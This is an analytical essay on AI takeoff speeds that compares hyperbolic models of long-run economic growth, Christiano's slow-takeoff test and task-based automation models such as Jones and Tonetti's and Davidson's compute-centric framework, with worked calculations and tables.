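He first drew a graph on which a hyperbolic curve appears as a straight line. The vertical axis gives equal space to each tenfold increase in output, and the horizontal axis to each tenfold reduction in the time left before 2047. The points lie close to the line, and the farming and industrial revolutions become "gentle ripples" on it.

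Large errors look small on a graph like this. Output rises about 46,000-fold over the whole period, so a point could be wrong by a factor of two and miss the line by only about 6% of the graph's height. The century after 1760 takes up about 7% of its width. The ripples are small only compared with twelve thousand years of growth, which is consistent with Roodman's finding that nineteenth-century growth was faster than the curve predicted. Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support a curve at all.

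The physicist Yakovenko needs more than one curve even to fit population. He finds that a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits well from 1700 to 2000, but that growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which would have given a population of only 0.8 billion today had it continued. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. He attributes the switch to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. His result counts against a single curve, but his explanation is hard to accept, because 1693 is almost seventy years before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution and well over a century before steam much affected output, even in Britain.

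Roodman added random shocks to the growth law in his simulations, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. At each moment the economy grows at the rate its size implies, plus or minus a shock. The shocks have lasting effects because later growth depends on the new size. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its growth for a long time afterwards.

After fitting the model to the real series, he ran it from 10,000 BCE to produce alternative histories. In a sample of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and some had still not exploded by 5000 CE. Across 10,000 runs, the real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The median date of explosion was 1527, and the chance of never exploding was about 1 in 100 million. If the model is right, an economic takeoff was almost certain, but its date depended largely on luck.

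Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The range measures uncertainty about the median, not the spread of possible explosion dates. The chance of no explosion drops to 1 in 10^69, but this number mainly reflects the model's design, in which nothing can permanently stop acceleration.

The curve behind the forecast fits the size of the world economy much better than its growth rate. Roodman's projections along it ($500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046) imply a B of about 0.56. On that curve, the world economy would have been worth about $79 trillion in 2019, close to the real figure, but it would have been growing by 6.4% a year, compared with an actual average of 3.7% since 2000. Roodman's own tests also show that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

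Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, presents the exercise as an outside view. He contrasts it with the reasonable inside view that population growth will fade, poor countries will finish catching up, and world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Hanson also took an outside view but found separate growth modes, so looking at the whole of history doesn't determine which pattern to extrapolate.

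Roodman also asked whether ordinary economics could produce such a curve. The inputs in his second model are labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three amounts to building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well doubles output again. Suppose each input starts at 1 and increases every generation by the economy's output. Each input goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, while output goes from 1 to 4, 36 and 1,764. Growth doesn't explode this way in Robert Solow's standard model because technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes. Roodman finds that implausible, since richer societies do more research.

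When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up to the same kind of model, output shot upwards and then crashed. He takes a prediction of infinite output as a sign that the system is unstable, and thinks the future could bring an explosion, a decline or some mixture of the two.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Population was higher than von Foerster's formula predicted at the time, so it didn't drop below the predicted curve until about 1993, according to historian Alan MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026).

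People had fewer children as they became richer, not because they ran out of food. Kremer lists several reasons that economists have proposed: when wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, and parents spend more on educating each child. In his model, the acceleration itself slows population growth, because faster technological progress raises incomes and population growth declines above a certain income.

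The richest countries reached this point long before 1968. In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson dates the change to about 1880. After that, extra output no longer led to extra people, which broke the feedback loop. Output per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

Davidson thinks the best explanation for steady growth, to which he gives about 75% probability, is that a rising number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, steady growth depends on a growing supply of researchers, and growth per head should slow over this century as populations level off. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible.

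This account explains why a curve that had fit well stopped fitting, but it also weakens the forecast of 2047. If the acceleration depended on turning output into people, it should not resume just because it lasted for ten thousand years. Roodman's one-variable model leaves out population, so its projection assumes that growth will keep accelerating as it did when more output led to more people. The forecast only makes sense if something else replaces population growth as the source of acceleration.

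### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson suggests that AI able to replace human workers in production and research could drive the feedback loop between ideas and output. An economy can use its extra output to build more computers even if people don't want more children, so the loop would run from ideas to output to AI systems and back to ideas. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, and finds it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

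Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when such a loop accelerates. They write output as

Y = A · K^β

where A is technology and K is everything that investment can add to, including machines that do people's work. If K doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^β before any improvement in technology. Research adds to A, but with diminishing returns. They measure these with a ratio, λ/φ, which is roughly the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates without limit if

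λ/φ + β > 1

Work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggests that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States. Growth becomes explosive if β and λ/φ add up to more than 1. Without AI, ordinary capital accounts for about 30% of output, so the total is only 0.62. If machines can do everything people do, β could be as high as 1 and the total 1.32. Doubling all the inputs would then multiply output by about 2.5, and the extra output could be invested in still more inputs. Because β only has to exceed 0.68, the argument holds even if doubling the machines falls well short of doubling output.

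Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument assumes that technology stands still but that the economy can build AI workers as it builds factories. They calculate that output would grow by more than 30% a year if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 times s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. For the cost, they start from an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, then divide the number it performs in a year by the number a dollar of hardware can perform in a year. This gives about $15,000, and at that price a savings rate of 20% is enough. The weak point is the assumption that AI software would use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

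The two arguments imply different patterns of growth. If technology keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising, as it did on the historical curve. If technology is fixed, the growth rate rises to a high level and stays there, which looks more like one of Hanson's growth modes.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They take seriously the possibility that governments will restrict AI, or that land, energy or tasks that machines cannot do will limit output. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per head would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Davidson replies that the organisers showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century, when the loop was already broken, and did not ask about advanced AI. That is a fair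 objection to the survey, but it isn't evidence that AI will restore the loop.

### What the curve implies for takeoff

A takeoff along such a curve would be continuous, and slow under Christiano's test. With Roodman's implied B of 0.56, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last, so a four-year doubling would be followed by one of 2.7 years, and a one-year doubling would come later. The curve would fail the test only if B were above 2. Hanson's smooth transition to a fourth growth mode fails it, so the test can distinguish between the two readings of history.

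Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast on Roodman's line. Output would double between mid-2034 and mid-2038, and growth would pass 30% a year around 2040. The first one-year doubling would start in late 2043, and the formula would reach infinity about three years later.

The old feedback loop, which ran through human population, could never have gone so fast because children take years to raise. AI Impacts notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would have required radical changes in fertility. Factories that make AI workers don't have this limit, so a loop restored with AI workers could follow the curve much further than human population could.

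But growth has not followed the curve for more than half a century, and a return to it might be abrupt even if the curve itself is smooth. As with Hanson's plateau, much depends on whether machines become able to do most tasks at about the same time. If so, β jumps, and the growth rate could rise sharply within a few years. Otherwise, β rises gradually past the threshold of 0.68, and growth accelerates very weakly at first.

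## The argument that AI will transform the economy gradually before it does so explosively

Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff is about what AI systems will already be doing to the economy in the years just before anybody has an extremely powerful AI. It doesn't depend on a curve fitted to ancient history.

### A slightly worse version first

*Takeoff speeds* argues from two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build the worse version first. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both hold, the powerful AI arrives in a world that its predecessors have already transformed. Christiano rejects the alternative, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between, and whoever builds the first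 powerful system gains a lead large enough to dominate the world (a "decisive strategic advantage").

The first premise is close to a truism, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Christiano supports the second with an argument about investment, which he and Yudkowsky discuss in their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half that sum on an AI that could transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits. This is a good reason to expect people to build the intermediate system if it is possible. But it doesn't show that half the money buys anything close to half the effect, and Yudkowsky thinks that a precursor with 95% of the technology can easily have almost none of the impact.

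Christiano answers most arguments for a jump by saying that an intermediate system will come first. He accepts that AI which can develop better AI will lead to runaway growth, but he argues that a system that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, and will speed up research by less. Similarly, today's AI takes a long time to deploy and very powerful AI might take very little, but he argues that some system in between will take an intermediate time.

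The objection Christiano finds strongest is that humans build power stations and chimpanzees don't, even though the two are biologically similar. If the AI that came just before a transformative one were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and there would be no period of gradual change. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a fairly simple change could greatly improve those abilities. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful, so they would already have made any simple change that greatly increased usefulness. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump from almost nothing to millions on the day it opened one, but a company interested in profit would not have waited years to do so.

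He also thinks the argument has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. There were excellent reasons to expect a jump in that case, but he hasn't found equally good ones for AI. He thinks big jumps are most common in small fields. In a large field, a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and people notice it and invest heavily before it catches up. The result is two continuous curves that cross, with plenty of data before the crossing. He still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

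### Why "slow" means more change, sooner

Suppose superintelligent AI will arrive in 14 years whether takeoff is fast or slow. If takeoff is fast, the economy might grow by 3% a year until then and end up about 50% larger. If takeoff is slow, the economy could double in eight years, again in the next four and again in the last two, and end up eight times as large. AI therefore has a greater effect before superintelligence arrives if takeoff is slow, which is what Christiano means when he writes that slower takeoff means faster progress.

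The comparison assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios. Yudkowsky objects that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so the curve they predict may start rising a little earlier but peak later. This is a fair correction to the slogan, but it doesn't affect the argument about the middle period.

The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean that AI is a long way off. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and says people are unlikely to stick to "continuous" and "discontinuous" because they have too many syllables.

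Christiano expects a slow takeoff to last only a few years. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, summarises his view as something like the Industrial Revolution but "10x-100x faster", and credits the phrase to a 2023 report by Davidson. The shorthand is useful, but the range is very wide. Britain's classic period of industrialisation, from 1760 to 1850, would take nine years at ten times the speed and eleven months at a hundred times. In Hanson's fitted model, the doubling time of world output fell from 96 years in 1750 to 14 in 2000. It would fall from about ten years to 17 months at ten times the speed, and from about a year to seven weeks at a hundred times.

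A comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes how people might experience a relatively gradual takeoff. In this scenario, American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Life becomes clearly strange during the second doubling, but a cautious observer concedes only at the end of it that the economy may be entering a faster growth mode.

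The textbook chapter also associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff with hyperbolic growth. Christiano's test sorts them differently.

### The test on an accelerating curve

A takeoff counts as slow only if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending then. Christiano expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

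If growth only ever speeds up, we just need to check whether output at least doubled in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

On the hyperbolic curve g = s · Y^B, each doubling takes 2^B times as long as the one after it. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore takes 2^B years, which is four years or less if B is 2 or less.

| B | Length of the doubling before the first one-year doubling | Growth of output in the four years before it | Takeoff |
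|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.5 years | 4.4-fold | slow |
| 1 | 2 years | 3-fold | slow |
| 2 | 4 years | 2-fold | slow, only just |
| 3 | 8 years | 1.65-fold | fast |

The row for B = 1 is simple to check. Output is then proportional to one over the time left until the formula reaches infinity, so each doubling takes half of the remaining time. A one-year doubling must therefore begin with two years left. Four years earlier, six years were left, so output triples over those four years.

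Historical estimates of B fall between about 0.5 and 1, far below the limit, so a return to the historical curve would be a slow takeoff.

### The test on a new growth mode

The result is the opposite for a new growth mode of the kind Hanson projects. If the old economy grows by 3% a year and the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, the new mode doubles 22.7 times a year, growing about 6.8 million-fold.

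With a CES power of 1, total output is the sum of the two modes. Take total output at the start of the first one-year doubling as 1. Over the year, the old economy grows to 1.03, so the new mode has to supply the other 0.97. To do that, it needs a starting size of only

0.97 / 6,800,000 ≈ 1/7,000,000

of the economy. Before then, it is far too small to affect the total. Growth in the previous four years is just 1.03^4 = 1.13, or 13%, and the takeoff is fast.

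With Hanson's power for the industrial transition, 0.094, the two modes complement each other and the new one shows up earlier. Let *u* be the ratio of the new mode to the old, raised to the power 0.094. The CES formula then becomes

total output = old mode × (1 + u)^(1/0.094) = old mode × (1 + u)^10.64

The ratio itself grows about 6.6 million-fold a year, but *u* grows only 4.37-fold, because 6,600,000^0.094 ≈ 4.37. The first one-year doubling begins when

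1.03 × ((1 + 4.37u) / (1 + u))^10.64 = 2

which gives u = 0.0194. Four years earlier, *u* was smaller by a factor of 4.37^4, or about 366, which makes it 0.00005. Output over those four years therefore grows by a factor of

1.03^4 × (1.0194 / 1.00005)^10.64 ≈ 1.13 × 1.23 ≈ 1.38

That is 38%, well short of a doubling, so this takeoff is fast as well.

| Year, counted from the start of the first one-year doubling | Growth of output |
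|---|---|
| Fourth year before | 3.2% |
| Third year before | 3.9% |
| Second year before | 6.8% |
| Year before | 21% |
| Doubling year | 100% |
| Year after | more than 1,100% |

The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, so the new mode can raise it substantially even with a tiny weight. When the doubling begins, the new mode's weight is only 1.9%, but its own rate, compounded continuously, is about 1,570% a year, so it adds 30 percentage points to the economy's growth rate.

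Whether takeoff is slow depends more on how fast the new mode grows than on its being a separate mode. If the old economy is still growing at 3%, takeoff is slow when the new mode's doubling time is longer than about seven months for a power of 1, or 4.4 weeks for a power of 0.094. Hanson's preferred estimates of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks imply a fast takeoff for both powers. But almost all of the range he gave in June 1998, from one month to four years, implies a slow takeoff if the new mode complements the old economy as industry did. The one-year doubling time projected in the Foresight Institute's paper implies a slow takeoff whatever the power. Past transitions provide so little evidence about the next doubling time that they can't settle whether a new growth mode would pass the test.

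The limit is lower for the lower power because complementarity spreads out the transition. With a power of 1, a new mode that doubles every month would be too small to notice for most of the four years before the first one-year doubling of output. With a power of 0.094, the same mode would raise total growth early enough for output to roughly double in those four years.

### How a small, fast sector can look like a jump

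In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano accepts that smooth growth can produce apparent jumps in the total. This happens, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials, when a small group grows much faster than everybody else but hardly affects the total until it is large. He finds this most convincing for the case where farming overtook hunting, though even there the break is less sharp in practice because better technology also helps people find food.

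He thinks AI could plausibly follow the same pattern. In his example, an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds 10. A doubling time of 18 months reproduces both numbers. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and the two parts simply add up, the path looks like this:

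| Years from the sector reaching a tenth of the economy | Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| −3 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 8.6% |
| +1.5 | 18% | 13% |
| +3 | 29% | 19% |
| +6 | 60% | 36% |

Six years before the sector reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds half a percentage point to total growth, too little to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Nine years later, the economy is growing six times as fast as it used to, even though the sector's own growth rate has stayed constant.

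Even so, Christiano judged that this was unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his test, given "the numbers involved and the actual degree of complementarity". He didn't publish a calculation, but the two growth modes above show why both considerations make a fast takeoff less likely. A sector that takes 18 months to double can never make the whole economy double in 12 months. In the example, output completes a four-year doubling a little over five years after the sector reaches a tenth of the economy, and it never doubles within one year. For a fast takeoff, the sector would have to double in less than seven months, and keep doing so until it dominated the economy. That limit assumes the sector can grow without inputs from the rest of the economy. If it needs materials, energy or human work from the old economy, the transition is more gradual, and the sector would have to double faster still.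 With as much complementarity as Hanson found for industry, it would have to double about once a month.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the sector will keep doubling every year or two. AI that improves AI, or factories that build more factories without people, could shorten the doubling time while the sector is still a small part of the economy. Christiano considers this the most promising argument for a fast takeoff, ahead of those he dismissed in his essay. The dispute is then about how quickly an automated sector could reproduce itself and how much it would still need from the rest of the economy.

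## Mechanization as a model of gradual, task-by-task automation

Whether a small, fast-growing AI sector suddenly transforms the economy depends on how much it still needs from other sectors. Growth economists study this by modeling production as a long list of tasks that machines take over one at a time. The tasks that people still do limit total output. On this view, mechanization has continued since the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny took over one task, steam engines and electric motors took over many more, and AI is the latest technology to do so.

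### From Zeira's tasks to weak links

The economist Joseph Zeira published the simplest version in 1998. People can do every task, and once somebody has invented a machine for a task, capital can do it instead. In the form given by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is technology and α is the weight of the tasks that machines do. If technology improves at a rate g, output per head grows in the long run at g/(1 − α). It grows faster than technology because some of the extra output goes into more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1% a year, output per head grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, and by 3% when they do two thirds.

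Mechanization should therefore have kept raising both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, a period that includes electrification and the computer. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested that people invent new tasks for workers as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues have a different explanation, in which the tasks are complements.

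They combine the tasks with the CES function that Hanson used for his growth modes, but describe it by its elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is Hanson's power. In Zeira's model, σ is 1. If σ is above 1, a fast-growing part of the economy can eventually drive total growth by itself. Hanson's estimate for industry gives a σ of 1.1, so in his model the old economy can delay a new growth mode but not stop it. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. When one task is scarce, output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of all the others, which makes the scarce task a weak link.

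Weak links also explain why a sector can shrink relative to the rest of the economy as it improves. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often make up a shrinking share of the economy, because their prices fall by more than people's purchases rise. Spending moves to whatever remains hard to produce. The share of income that goes to machines therefore rises when machines take over new tasks and falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper.

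Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at 2% a year, and capital's share of income at about a third. Workers still earn the other two thirds, although hardly any tasks are left for them. Growth can therefore stay steady even if mechanization never ends. But this balance requires that machines never get better at the tasks they already do. If they also improve, growth usually speeds up or capital's share changes.

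The same reasoning applies to research. Automating a fixed fraction of research tasks gives the economy a one-off boost, after which the scarcity of human researchers limits growth again. If machines do all the tasks, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

### What a free task is worth

Americans spend about 2% of GDP on software. Suppose AI made it free and unlimited. With σ at one half, the formula is simple enough to do by hand:

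output compared with today = 1 / (0.02/x + 0.98)

where x is the amount of software compared with today. Twice as much software raises output by 1%, ten times as much by 1.8%, and an infinite amount by 2.04%. Half of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and after that the other 98% of the economy is the constraint.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general rule. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

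(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

The elasticity hardly matters for software, but it matters a great deal once AI can do most tasks. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) cites a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That matches the table's figure for an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.67, the same change would quadruple output.

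"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition because it leaves the displaced workers idle. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive work is a third of GDP, and making it free adds 19% when σ is 0.3. If the displaced workers instead took the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, and investment in more machines would add to that. The rule therefore gives the immediate effect of a free task, and the eventual effect would be larger.

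The rule also implies a limit on how much Britain's transformed trades could raise total output. If textiles, metals and machine-making had the same share of costs in 1851 as of employment (13.4%), and σ was one half, making all their products free would have raised British output by about 15%, or by a third if their workers had moved into other trades. Exporting cloth loosened this limit somewhat.

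### The American record since 1950

Jones and Tonetti asked how much of past growth came from automation. They begin with the surprising result that switching from a worker to a machine does not itself add to growth. A firm switches as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs don't change at that point. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task and people mostly don't. This fits steam's late contribution to British growth, since an engine only slightly better than a water wheel did little for a mill at first.

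The growth of total factor productivity then has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. On individual tasks, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

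To separate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast tasks passed from people to machines. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and judge which ones machines did in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement". For private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, more of each one gets done. With σ at 0.3, this effect explains all of the measured growth in what a worker contributes, leaving none to attribute to people improving.

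| Sector | Productivity growth, % a year | Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | Growth lost if automation had stopped (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
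| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last column shows how much productivity growth would have been lost if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over another task. For private business since 1950, the loss is at least 87%. Machines would have become very good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but those tasks would have become so cheap that they made up little of the economy, and the tasks machines didn't do would have limited growth. The figures for single industries are lower mainly because most of them start in 1987, which leaves less time for the loss to build up.

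These estimates are not very firm. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. By the end of March the figure was 87%, though it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead in private business shrinks from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1, and the main finding largely disappears.

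There is better evidence that tasks are complements. Computer chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend an ever larger share of their budgets on it. Instead, computers' share of income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital as a whole and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, which puts an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

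### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between output and ideas. In their model, research improves machines until they can take over more tasks, including tasks in research. They run one scenario that continues the pattern of private business since 1950 and a faster one, "Moore's Law Everywhere", that assumes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

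Jones's slides from May 2026 give newer results than the March paper. If the past continues, growth creeps up from 2.0% a year to 3.0% over several decades, and by 2060 incomes are about 15% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. The fast scenario looks like this:

| Year | Growth, % a year | Income per person compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.7 | – |
| 2030 | 7.3 | 1.5 times |
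| 2040 | 13.0 | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | – | 23.5 times |

In the March version of the fast scenario, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this explosion is continuous, and takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because output doubles over four years in the 2040s before it doubles within any one year. The dates shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at more than twice its usual rate, as if the whole economy had begun to behave like the computer industry that year. Starting it later would make all the dates later.

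One number decides whether growth in the model eventually explodes:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / G

Here h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks (assumed to be 0.5% a year), x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and G is the growth rate of total output, about 3%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With σ at 0.3, the threshold is a takeover rate of 1.75% a year, and the measured rate is 1.7%. The cautious scenario is therefore far too close to the threshold to tell which side the American economy is on. Even just below the threshold, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

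The model also has three versions of the very long run. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people always keep 3% of the tasks. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth ends up infinite in the first and very low in the second. Yet in the cautious scenario, all three look the same for the next 75 years.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Producing more requires strengthening nearly every link in a chain, but an attacker can cause harm by breaking just one. For example, someone could use AI to attack the financial system before robots can rewire a house.

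### Is the pace too cautious?

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but argues for faster growth. The blogger expects at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the model's fast scenario. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate a century-long pattern in which the last tasks take very long to automate. Their examples include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger thinks that pattern ended about a decade ago, when developers began to build systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. The data behind the model stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change.

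According to the post, the newest version of the model uses an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The blogger thinks this change doesn't matter, because the elasticity only measures how badly the tasks humans still do hold back the rest, and it becomes irrelevant once machines do every task. That is correct within the model, but it leaves open when machines will do every task. For that, the blogger relies on a forecast that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. The post's evidence is mostly about software and other cognitive tasks, where progress has been very fast, and extending it to physical work is largely an assumption. The blogger also accepts that other weak links, such as energy, will limit growth after 2030.

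Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously each takes production bottlenecks. But a model can include bottlenecks and still produce explosive growth. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent one in which innovations in one field help others. Growth in that model can become infinite if machines take over tasks fast enough.

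### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used similar mathematics but reached a very different answer. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that using the AI would be profitable and that organisations could deploy it within a year if they made it a priority.

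Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of operations used to train an AI, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result doubles effective compute. He assumes AI becomes more capable as effective compute rises, so the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system.

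Nobody knew the size of that gap, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the estimate as a collection of "hand-wavy considerations". The AI of the time was about eleven powers of ten short of a median guess for human-level AI. It also seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, so Davidson subtracted part of that distance and set the upper end at nine. At the other extreme, brain size differs by less than one power of ten between more and less able people. He settled on a range from one to nine, with values around four (a 10,000-fold increase) most likely.

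He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, as investors paid for larger training runs. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross. But AI would also be doing a growing share of the research on software and chips, which shortens the later stages. Davidson gives a rough example of how strong this effect could be:

1. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years. One doubling then costs 40,000 researcher-years.
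2. By the time AI can do all the work, the easy improvements have gone, and a doubling costs 100 times as much, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A tenth of the computers that trained the system could run 100 million copies.
4. If each copy works as well as a person, 100 million of them do 4 million years' work in about two weeks. Davidson puts the first doubling at about a month.

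The full model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, each with a range of possible values. Davidson sampled from those ranges many times, and his central estimate was that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about three years. He expected AI far beyond human level within another year. His central date for human-level AI was 2043, with investment surging from about 2034. Astral Codex Ten said in 2023 that 2034 was much too late for the surge, which has since begun.

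Davidson's model also includes bottlenecks, using a CES power of −0.5 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.67). The full *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that an infinite supply of cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold until people built more physical capital or improved technology. Davidson therefore distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and considers his framework more reliable for capabilities. His figures leave out possible delays from regulation and slow adoption.

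Davidson measures impact by how much shorter each doubling of world output is than the one before. In Roodman's data, each doubling was between 2 and 2.7 times shorter than the last from 1100 to 1913, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution. Since then, the factor has always been below 2. Davidson expects it to be 3 or 4 for a couple of doublings as AI takes off, then slightly less than 2. By this measure, the AI transition would be sharper than industrialization, but not by a huge margin.

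### What later models changed

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, combines computing power, algorithms and automation in one model of the economy, and users can test their own assumptions in an online version. Most of the other successors are narrower and examine only whether AI research could speed itself up through better software, with no additional computers or people. Several models from 2025 started at the point when AI can do all AI research and treated research effort as a single quantity, so that enough poor researchers could always match a brilliant one.

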